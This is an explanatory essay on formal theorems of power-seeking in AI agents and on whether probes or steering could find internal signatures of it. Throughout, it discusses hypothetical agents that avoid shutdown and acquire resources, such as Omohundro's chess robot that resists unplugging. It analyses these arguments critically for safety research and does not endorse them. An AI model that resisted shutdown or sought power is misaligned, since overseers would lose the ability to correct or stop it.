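# Power-seeking as a feature of environments and its possible internal signatures in agents

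## The question and the terms it needs

In research on artificial agents, power-seeking means taking actions that lead to situations from which the agent could achieve many different goals. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about it because staying switched on and gathering resources both keep goals within reach, and an agent that does either can come into conflict with people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) gives the best-known formal definition, which depends entirely on where an action leads and not on what goes on inside the agent.

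Their running example is a small map in which an agent stands at a fork with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent cannot leave. The left door opens on a lobby with two corners beyond it. The agent can stay in the lower corner indefinitely, but it must leave the upper corner on the step after it enters. The right door opens on the same layout, except that the agent can stay in either corner. No path leads back to the fork. The agent therefore has two places to settle if it goes right, one if it goes left, and no further choices after shutdown.

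Suppose the agent goes right. Anyone who has the map can call that step power-seeking without knowing why the agent took it, and on this map the same step could have several causes. The agent's only goal may be the lower right corner. It might turn right at every fork because that habit was rewarded in training, or it might have chosen at random. Or it might contain something that estimates how many destinations each door keeps open and picks the door with more.

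What inside an agent could indicate a tendency to make power-seeking choices, and would the same sign mean the same thing in a different environment?

An internal signature is a measurable feature of an agent's internal states that indicates a tendency to seek power. It could be a quantity that tracks the value of open options, a goal of gaining resources or surviving, or, in a language model, a pattern of activity that accompanies power-seeking talk or action. A single map may not be enough to identify one. At the fork, the right-hand door is also the door that leads to more destinations, so a researcher who finds a signal that rises whenever the agent prefers that door cannot tell which of the two properties it tracks. If the map is redrawn so that the left room has five corners to settle in and the right room has one, an agent that counts destinations switches to the left door, while an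 agent with a habit of turning right still turns right. A signature is stable across environments if it keeps its meaning, accuracy and effect on behaviour through changes like this one.

### Describing the environment

The formal results describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving between states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents an MDP as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions with their results.

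A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing at the fork. It has to include everything about the past that still affects the future, a requirement called the Markov property. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as going left, and a transition is the move to the next state. At the fork every transition is certain, but in general an action only determines how probable each next state is. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office and runs on a battery that is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans when the battery is high, the battery stays high with some probability and otherwise drops to low.

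A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can robot.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, for instance 1 to the lower right corner and 0 to every other state. In the theorems about power-seeking, it represents the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states alone, while the can robot's rewards also depend on its actions, as is common in textbooks.

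The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 1/2, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its size. The optimal value of a state is the largest total discounted reward an agent can expect from it under one reward function. If that function gives a reward of 1 in the lower right corner and 0 elsewhere, the best plan from the fork is to go right, pass through the lobby, enter the corner after two steps and stay there. With γ = 1/2, the optimal value of the fork is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

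How much the future counts can change which door is best. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 3 in the left lobby, which it passes through only once, and a reward of 1 at each step in the lower right corner, where it can stay for good. At γ = 1/2 the left door is worth 1.5 and the right door 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the left door is worth 2.7 and the right door 8.1.

An optimal policy achieves the optimal value from every state. Every finite MDP with discounting has at least one deterministic optimal policy, a standard result that appears in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The theorems about power-seeking apply to optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents learning by trial and error in large environments rarely have optimal policies, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

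To measure power without fixing a single goal, Turner and colleagues score each state by its optimal value averaged over many reward functions, with some adjustments, and call the score POWER. An action seeks more power than an alternative if the states it leads to have at least as much expected POWER, so power-seeking is always a comparison between actions. Option value is a broader term for the same intuition. It is the value a state has because of the choices it keeps open, whichever goal the agent later pursues.

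By design, none of this vocabulary describes the inside of an agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents the framework as one that applies whatever the agent's senses, memory and control apparatus are like. The agent is whatever selects the actions. The chapter counts even the computation of reward as part of the environment, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Someone who writes down a reward function for an agent therefore makes no claim about what the agent contains.

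### Looking inside the agent

If the agent is a neural network, we can measure its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from its input to its output. The activations at one layer form a long list, or vector. At our fork, the vector to examine is the one the network computes just before it picks a door.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations without changing the network. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights together define one direction in the space of possible activations. For example, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether the model will call an external tool. According to *RAPTOR* (2026), which proposes an improved linear probe, more flexible probes can predict better but do not yield a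 single reusable direction, while linear probes can be brittle when data are scarce.

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. In the tool-calling example, the researchers average the activations from cases where the model called the tool, average those from cases where it did not, and subtract the second average from the first. While the model runs, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations to induce the tool call, or subtract it to suppress the call.

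A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe may be able to read the number of corners in each room from the activations of an agent that always turns right, because the agent has to recognise rooms to walk through them. Steering gives more direct evidence about behaviour, though a large artificial push along a direction may change what the network does even if that direction has little effect on its ordinary choices.

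Researchers often steer a model with the direction a probe has found. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests whether the same direction works for both. Earlier comparisons it reviews found that a trained probe and a simple difference of averages can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when added to the activations. Its own results separate the probing direction from the steering direction fairly clearly for truthfulness and sentiment, and less clearly for whether a model knows an answer. So a good probe for power-seeking, if someone had one, would not necessarily provide a good direction for steering it.

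### Incentive, behaviour and disposition

The word "power-seeking" covers three things that are easy to run together.

Power-seeking can refer to an incentive, which is the fact that gaining power serves a particular goal in a particular environment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies incentives with diagrams that show which variables affect which. In one example, a system recommends posts to a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together influence how often the user clicks. If the goal is clicks, then control over the user's opinions is a means to it, whether or not the designers want the system to use it. Such a diagram leaves the policy, the rule for making the decision, unspecified, so one can work out the incentive before any agent exists. The can-collecting robot has a more modest incentive of the same type. Recharging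 collects no cans, but if searching on a low battery usually ends in a rescue that carries a large penalty, and waiting brings in little, a robot that gives enough weight to the future does best by recharging.

Power-seeking can also refer to a piece of behaviour, such as the step through the right door. The formal definition captures this sense, since it ranks actions by where they lead. It doesn't cover why the agent acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction between intention, which relates to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, and an incentive to control something, which depends on whether optimal policies would gain or lose from that control.

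Finally, it can refer to a disposition, a fact about how one agent would act across a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. People usually mean this when they worry that a particular system "is power-seeking". Dispositions are harder to measure than behaviour because any test samples only some of the circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of current tests of AI systems, which tend to reduce a disposition to a single rate that depends on the mix of situations in the test. The paper instead treats a disposition as a hidden quantity and infers it from many responses, with a separate estimate of how much of the disposition each task calls for or tolerates. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks that had been held back. The paper measured risk aversion, introversion,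 a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to give opinions on things one does not know about, but not power-seeking. Its method uses only a system's answers, so it does not show whether power-seeking has an internal signature.

Each of the three can occur without the others. A badly trained can robot has an incentive to recharge but never does. An agent that chooses at random at the fork may take the power-seeking door without being disposed to take such doors. An agent with a firm disposition to keep its options open will show no sign of it in a building with only a single corridor.

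### Where the idea comes from

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things, including survival and resources, raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Neither paper relies much on the word "power", as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Later writers grouped these goals under that term.

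In the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it could play no more chess once it was off. Such a robot values survival instrumentally, as a means to playing chess. Humans often also value survival terminally, for its own sake, but according to Bostrom an artificial agent need not. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that people feel and sometimes resist. He observed that people have no drive to file a tax return, even though doing so is useful for many human goals.

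Bostrom's thesis moves from an incentive to a prediction about agents in a single sentence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he has other values that conflict with doing so.

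Later theorems made the first half of Bostrom's sentence precise, under assumptions about the form of the agent's goals and the situations it faces. Turner and colleagues model the setting as a finite Markov decision process (MDP) and the agent as an optimal policy. The second half of the sentence is a claim about trained agents, each of which has one particular set of internal states and seldom an optimal policy.

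## Power as a property of states in an environment

Turner and colleagues base POWER on average optimal value because it fits one philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They then correct the average in two ways.

### The definition of POWER

The POWER of a state s at discount rate γ is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions R, drawn from a probability distribution that the analyst chooses. V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. Optimal value assumes the agent follows the best plan for R, so POWER measures how well an agent would do, on average, if it received a random goal on arriving in s and then pursued that goal perfectly.

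The first correction subtracts R(s). The agent is already in s and cannot change the reward for being there, so that reward does not reflect its control over the future.

The second correction is the factor (1 − γ)/γ. Without it, the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards average 1/2, the shutdown state has an average optimal value of 1 at γ = 0.5 and of 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent has no control in either case. After R(s) is removed, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by that sum, which gives a weighted average of future rewards on the same scale as a single reward.

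Turner and colleagues calculate the power of three states in the map with the fork, assuming each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the shutdown state the agent gets the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2. So the POWER of shutdown is 1/2 at any discount rate.

From the lower right corner, the agent can stay where it is or move to the upper right corner and stay there. It picks the corner with the larger reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, and the agent collects the larger reward at every step, so the POWER is 2/3.

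From the lower left corner, the agent can also stay or move up, but the upper corner sends it back after one step. The agent does best to stay if the lower corner has the larger reward, and to alternate between the corners if the upper one does. Either way, it collects the larger of the two rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the lower corner's reward on the steps between. The larger reward averages 2/3, and the lower corner's reward averages 1/2. Each even step weighs γ times as much as the odd step before it, so the weighted average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

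| State | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower left corner | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Lower right corner | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The difference in POWER between the two corners depends on how much future reward counts. With γ close to 0, only the next step matters, and from either lower corner the agent can reach either corner of that room in one step, so the left corner's POWER also approaches 2/3. With γ close to 1, the left corner's POWER falls towards 7/12, because the agent can't stay in the upper corner and so loses some reward on every second step.

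POWER can never exceed the expected value of the largest reward on the map. With eight states, as here, that maximum is 8/9, and a state would have this POWER if the agent could go from there to any state in one step and stay. If two states each lead to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. So for an agent that gives much weight to the future, walking through an open door hardly changes POWER, but walking through a door that locks behind it can change POWER a lot.

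### Power-seeking as a comparison

One action is power-seeking compared with another if it leads to states with higher expected POWER. At the fork, each of the two doors leads to a lobby with the same POWER as the lower corner behind it. At γ = 0.5, going right therefore leads to a POWER of 0.667, going left to 0.611 and shutting down to 0.5. Going left is power-seeking compared with shutting down, but not compared with going right.

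If an action has uncertain results, the comparison weights each result by its probability. Suppose the right door works only half the time and otherwise leads to shutdown. The expected POWER of going right is then (0.667 + 0.5)/2 = 0.583, and going left becomes the more power-seeking action.

### Why most goals favour the larger side

Uniform, independent rewards are only one choice of distribution. Turner and colleagues compare the shapes of the two sides of the map to get a result that does not depend on that choice.

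From the lower left corner, an agent can stay for good or alternate between the corners. From the lower right corner, it can stay, alternate, or move up and stay there. If we relabel the map by swapping the two lower corners with each other and the two upper corners with each other, the two routes on the left become two of the three routes on the right. The right side is then said to contain a copy of the left. The relabelling has to consist of swaps, so that applying it twice restores the original map, and the copy only needs to include routes that are strictly best for at least one reward function.

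The same swap can be applied to rewards. Suppose a reward function R gives 1 to both left corners and 0 to every other state. At γ = 0.5, the lower left corner has value 2 and the lower right corner has value 0. Swapping the rewards exchanges these two values.

This reversal works for every reward function that favours the left corner. Call the swapped function R′, and write L and R̂ for the optimal values of the lower left and lower right corners. Then

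R̂(R′) ≥ L(R) > R̂(R) ≥ L(R′)

The first step holds because, under R′, the agent on the right can follow the copied routes and collect the same reward that the agent on the left collected under R. The middle step is the assumption that R favours the left. The last step is the first with R and R′ exchanged, which works because a second swap turns R′ back into R. So R′ favours the right. Swapping never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each function favouring the left has its own partner favouring the right. The paper proves this for averages over distributions of reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case.

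"Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways of assigning its values to the states favour the larger side as favour the smaller one. This is a fairly weak condition, since equal numbers satisfy it. If one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, each door is better for three of the eight possible reward functions. If two states have a reward of 1, there are 28 possibilities. At γ = 0.9, the right door is better for 13 of them, the left door is better for 11, and the doors tie for 4.

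Exact copies are hard to find in environments with irregular chance events or uneven layouts. Turner and colleagues' second result applies to agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. Only where these agents can end up matters, so it is enough to compare sets of final destinations. The result covers shutdown in a wide class of environments, because shutdown is a single destination and an agent that avoids it can usually reach others. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost gets one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions on Pac-Man's screens, even though most of those functions are very different from the game's score.

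### When seeking POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal agents go where POWER is higher. An appendix to the same paper has a counterexample, in which the agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

The following layout produces those values. From the north room, the agent can stay or move to the north-east room. From the north-east room, it can stay or move to a third room, where it must remain. It can never go back. An agent in the north room can therefore settle in any of three rooms, and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. From the north-east room, it can settle in two. But the agent only has a reason to go north if the north room has the largest reward of the three, which happens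 a third of the time. Otherwise, its destination is one of the other two rooms, and going north first would waste a step.

POWER averages over goals the agent might have, but an agent that already knows its goal has no use for most of the options in that average, so the action that seeks the most POWER may not be optimal. Suppose two doors lead to separate sets of final destinations, and one set contains a copy of the other. Then for most reward functions, taking the door to the larger set seeks more POWER and is at least as often optimal as taking the other door, for an agent that maximises average reward. The detour layout doesn't meet this condition, but Turner and colleagues think forks that do are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

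### How far the result depends on the choice of goals

POWER is sensitive to the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gives 1 to shutdown and 0 elsewhere, shutdown has the highest POWER on the map. Even if the other rewards stay as they were and only the reward for shutdown is instead drawn from between 0.8 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 0.9. This is more than the lower right corner has, although the agent still can't do anything once it is shut down.

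Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to POWER because he wants a measure of power to track the ability to make outcomes different, not how valuable the reachable outcomes already are. He also wants to avoid relying on a distribution over goals, which critics see as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems. He proposes an ordering instead, in which one situation is at least as powerful as another if an agent could do at least as well from it under every possible goal. For example, a room with all its doors unlocked ranks at least as high as the same room with one door locked, since an agent that doesn't need that door can ignore it.

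Oberman's ordering leaves many pairs of situations unranked. It doesn't rank the left and right sides of the fork, for example, because an agent whose goal lies in the left room does better on the left. Oberman points out that numerical measures of power that are consistent with his ordering can disagree with one another only about these unranked pairs. The claim that the right side of the fork has more power therefore depends entirely on how one weighs the goals.

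To avoid depending on a single distribution of rewards, Turner and colleagues count reassignments of rewards. For every distribution that favours the left corner, a swapped one favours the right. But counting gives every reassignment equal weight. They acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turning a count of goals into a forecast requires an account of how agents come to have one goal rather than another, which depends on training.

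### Does POWER describe an agent?

Calculating POWER requires the transitions between states, a distribution over reward functions and a discount rate, but no measurements of an agent. For example, someone could compute the POWER of every room in a building before anyone had built a robot to move through it.

But it could be objected that the discount rate and the goals are features of an agent, and that perfect play certainly is.

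The distribution over goals is the easiest of these to answer. It describes goals that an agent might have, and no agent needs to have any of them. The analyst chooses the distribution, and that choice affects the result, as the shutdown example shows.

The discount rate more plausibly describes an agent, since it expresses how much the agent's goal weighs the future, and it can change which of two states has more POWER. Suppose that from state A the agent can step into any of three rooms, all of which lead straight to the same final room. From state B it must first cross a corridor and can then settle in either of two rooms. With uniform rewards, A has a POWER of 0.625 and B has 0.583 at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 A has 0.525 and B has 0.65. Where one side contains a copy of the other, the result for most distributions holds at every discount rate. In other cases, a claim about which state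 has more power needs to specify the discount rate.

The most serious difficulty is that the definition assumes perfect play. Turner and colleagues raise this problem themselves with the example of a lottery. There is a policy under which you pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

The formal version has five final states and an astronomically large number of actions. From the start, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the others to the fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn to reach three of the five final states, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the right-hand state has a POWER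 of 3/4 under perfect play, and the left-hand state has 2/3. The exploring agent knows how to reach only one final state from the right, so the right-hand state is worth 1/2 to it, and the left-hand state is still worth 2/3. The agent therefore gains usable power by going left, although the right-hand state has higher POWER under the standard definition.

To handle such cases, the appendix replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would follow for each reward function. This measure, called suboptimal POWER, does depend on the agent, so an agent can gain power by learning while staying in the same state. In the example, suboptimal POWER at the start is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows three final states, and 5/6 for one that plays perfectly.

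Even this version measures only competence, meaning how well an agent's behaviour would adapt to different goals. It gives no information about what the agent wants. Calculating it requires knowing what the agent would do under every reward function, including those it will never have. If rewards are uniform and independent, an agent that behaves the same way under all of them has a suboptimal POWER of 1/2 in every state of every map, because each step brings an average reward of 1/2. Turner and colleagues use this reasoning for a random agent, but it applies equally to one that always turns right.

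Facts about the agent also enter through the choice of what counts as a state. Suppose we add to each state a record of all the actions taken so far. The map becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of successors and no two paths rejoin, and with independent, identically distributed rewards every state has the same POWER. The building hasn't changed, so power may seem to depend on how we draw the map. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of the task together determine what the states are. On this view, if an agent works from the game screen, its states are screens, and we can't choose to add a log of button presses.

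If that is right, POWER depends on the agent's interface, meaning what it can distinguish and do, but not on its motives. Turner has since become sceptical of the result for a different reason. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the result, Turner calls the technical claims correct but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because they misrepresent the role of reward in training.

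### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, propose an older measure, called empowerment, that does not depend on goals. They treat an agent's actions as the input to a channel and its observation n steps later as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the largest number of bits the observation can carry about the actions, across all ways of choosing them. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it observes.

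When the result of every action is certain, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013). On an open grid, an agent that moves one cell at a time can be in any of 61 cells after five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then add a box that the agent can push. Near the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent controls the box's position as well as its own. If the agent cannot sense the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because only influence the agent can observe counts.

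Like POWER, empowerment has a value whether or not the agent computes it. The transition probabilities determine it without any reward, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) stress in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. The analyst chooses a number of steps instead of a discount rate, and that choice can matter too. In the upper left corner of the fork map, the agent's empowerment is 0 bits over one step, because its only move is back down, and 1 bit over two steps.

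The two lower corners have the same empowerment but different POWER. From either one, the agent can be in exactly two places after any given number of steps, so both have an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon. Their POWER values are 0.611 and 0.667. The corners differ in whether the agent can stay in the upper corner once it gets there, which empowerment doesn't capture because it depends only on where the agent can be at the final step.

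Turner and colleagues give similar examples and suggest that counting whole paths instead of end points might fix the problem. It does in this example, since there are five possible three-step paths from the lower left corner (2.32 bits) and eight from the lower right (3 bits).

That repair does not remove another kind of disagreement. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use the version of empowerment that counts whole paths. They imagine an assistant that can give a person one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches the person can flip, but it puts all four of their possible goals out of reach. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second freezes the switches and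 lets the person reach any of the four goals, but it has only 13 paths, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would provide the board.

Whether POWER does better on this example depends on the distribution of rewards. If each reward function rewards only one of the four goals, the board has a POWER of 0 and the useful interface has a POWER of 1. If every state has its own independent uniform reward, each of the 128 switch patterns is as likely to be the most rewarding as any other state. With γ close to 1, the board then has a POWER of about 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the useful interface.

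Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where the agent takes a single action and every outcome is a possible goal, so there are no useless switches. There, their measure of goal attainment ranks states exactly as POWER does when each reward function rewards one outcome. On average, it ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way as empowerment did.

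## From most goals to a particular trained agent

A theorem about most reward functions does not by itself predict what one robot will do at the fork. The prediction needs several more premises:

1. On this map, avoiding shutdown serves most goals at least as well as shutting down.
2. The robot has a goal.
3. The robot's goal is as likely to belong to that majority as a goal picked at random.
4. The robot pursues its goal well enough to choose the action that serves it.
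5. So the robot will probably avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved the opening claim, which concerns only the map and a way of counting goals. The remaining steps to the conclusion concern the robot or the people who trained it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced competent pursuit of a goal with a much weaker condition. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replaced the random draw from all goals with a draw from the goals that fit an agent's training. No theorem establishes that the robot has a goal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it does. Turner and Tadepalli don't need this assumption, but for that reason one can infer little from their result about what the robot contains.

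### Retargetability

A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal parameter easily moves its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The goal parameter is whatever input sets the target, such as a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man who can end the game by dying to a nearby ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose he picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Of the six ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes, two make him choose the ghost and four make him choose a fruit.

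The same count works for any three utilities. If Pac-Man picks the ghost under some assignment, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes him pick the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him pick the apple. Different swaps never produce the same assignment, so each assignment that leads to death has two partners of its own that lead to survival. If n such swaps are available, at least n times as many assignments favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. If ties count towards the larger set, its share is at least n/(n + 1).

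The argument doesn't require Pac-Man to choose well. If he picks the outcome with the lowest utility, he still gets fruit in four of the six cases. If he picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, he always eats fruit in the two cases where the ghost is worth 0 and has an even chance of dying in the other four, so death is never more likely than fruit. Even a Pac-Man who ignores utilities and picks among the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable. One who always walks into the ghost does not, because no change to the utilities makes him eat fruit instead.

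On the map with the fork, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can settle in shutdown, in the lower left corner or in either of the right-hand corners. There are therefore three ways to swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another resting place. The theorem then implies that, whatever the rewards are, at least three-quarters of the ways of assigning them to states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues had earlier shown this for at least half. In a richer environment the share could be much larger. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

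The decision procedure can also be a training algorithm, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple. The first room holds a key, and other rooms hold swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the designer assigns a weight to each kind of item and rewards the agent for what it holds at the end. The basic form of DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets the key, so the choice of weights doesn't affect what it learns. It is therefore not retargetable away from the first room, but an algorithm that can explore three rooms further is. If that algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room because the key outweighs the sword, swapping the two weights makes it train an agent that leaves. For an ideal player that knows the whole level, at least three-quarters of the ways of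 assigning the weights favour leaving.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn many tasks. But they treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. The trained agent may be quite inflexible. For example, a training process is retargetable if rewarding the right-hand corner produces an agent with a habit of turning right and rewarding the left-hand corner produces one with a habit of turning left, even though neither agent represents a goal.

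They also speculate that a very capable agent may optimise goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument. He is right that it goes beyond the theorem, which relates rewards to behaviour and has no term for what happens inside the agent.

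### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and training favours some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar therefore consider only the goals compatible with an agent's training. Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

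The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions were best in the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward getting the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar then consider the agent in a state it has never visited, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. They reason that rewards in unvisited states made no difference during training, so swapping them leaves a goal training-compatible.

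The exchange swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state, meaning a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other reward repeatedly. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, a charging room has a reward of 1, and the agent's future visits to the room add up to three after discounting. Then shutdown is worth 5 and the room is worth 3. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and the room is worth 15.

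The swap reverses the choice whenever the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. If the agent can enter the room only on every tenth step, its visits add up to 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and to 9.6 at γ = 0.99, so more states pass this threshold as the agent gives more weight to the future. If n states pass it, swapping turns each goal under which the agent chooses shutdown into n goals under which it avoids shutdown. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is half for one such state and 90% for nine.

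Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions, each of which has a job in the argument.

| Assumption | What it does |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal during training | Lets a reward function stand for what the agent pursues in a new situation |
| Training picks the goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set | Turns a share of goals into a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | Makes the rewards a finite list with entries to swap |
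| No reward is negative | Ensures that the other states on the agent's route cannot cost it anything |
| The discount rate is high | Makes repeated visits worth more than a single visit to shutdown |
| The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state | Ensures that training left open the reward of every state it can reach |

The proof depends on two further conditions. The first is that shutdown gives a reward only once. On the fork map it gives one at every step, so swapping its reward with that of a room the agent can enter only occasionally might not change the agent's choice. The second is that no action left untried in training could have taken the agent from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. Otherwise, raising the unfamiliar state's reward could make that action the best one, and the new goal would no longer fit the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar rule out travel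 from the unfamiliar state to familiar ones, but not travel in the other direction.

The assumption of a random draw is harder to defend, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Besides "reach the coin" and "reach the end", the training-compatible set contains every function that fits the training levels and assigns arbitrary rewards on levels where the coin has moved. A uniform draw would nearly always pick one of these, and the agent's behaviour on the new levels would show no pattern. Instead, the agent ran to the end, as if it had kept a simple rule from training. To predict whether such a rule would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, we need to know which rules training tends to produce.

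Krakovna and Kramar define a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours. They then treat the goal as equivalent to a reward function, and their proof uses only the reward function. They do not train a network or measure internal representations. Their theorem would apply to an agent with an internal goal, but it cannot be used to tell whether an agent has one.

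### What follows from a random goal

In these theorems, "most" means most rearrangements of a reward function. Thorstad asks why rearrangements should matter to an agent that already has its goal. Such an agent maximises its own reward function, and its calculation already includes any uncertainty it has about rewards, so it has no reason to consider what it would have done under a rearranged function. The theorems are relevant to its behaviour only if its designers or its environment could easily have given it one of the other rearrangements, which is a claim about how much control people have over training.

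In his later paper, Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime ranks highest in three-quarters of the possible ways to assign the values, up from half. His chance of being a criminal has not risen, because the longer list of crimes played no part in forming his values.

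The theorems still hold under this objection, but the fact that a large share of goals favour power-seeking no longer implies that a trained agent is likely to seek power, unless someone can show that training resembles shuffling rewards between states. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection by letting training fix the rewards in familiar states, though they still shuffle the rewards in unfamiliar states.

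Thorstad also argues that capable systems learn enough about morality to avoid disastrous goals. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it can recognise those reasons, but weaker evidence of how it would act if it could carry out such a plan.

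Thorstad notes that avoiding shutdown is far less than permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument for catastrophic risk requires. An agent could value keeping its options open without valuing this enough to cause a catastrophe. This limits what the theorems can show about catastrophic risk, though an agent that resisted shutdown would still be a problem.

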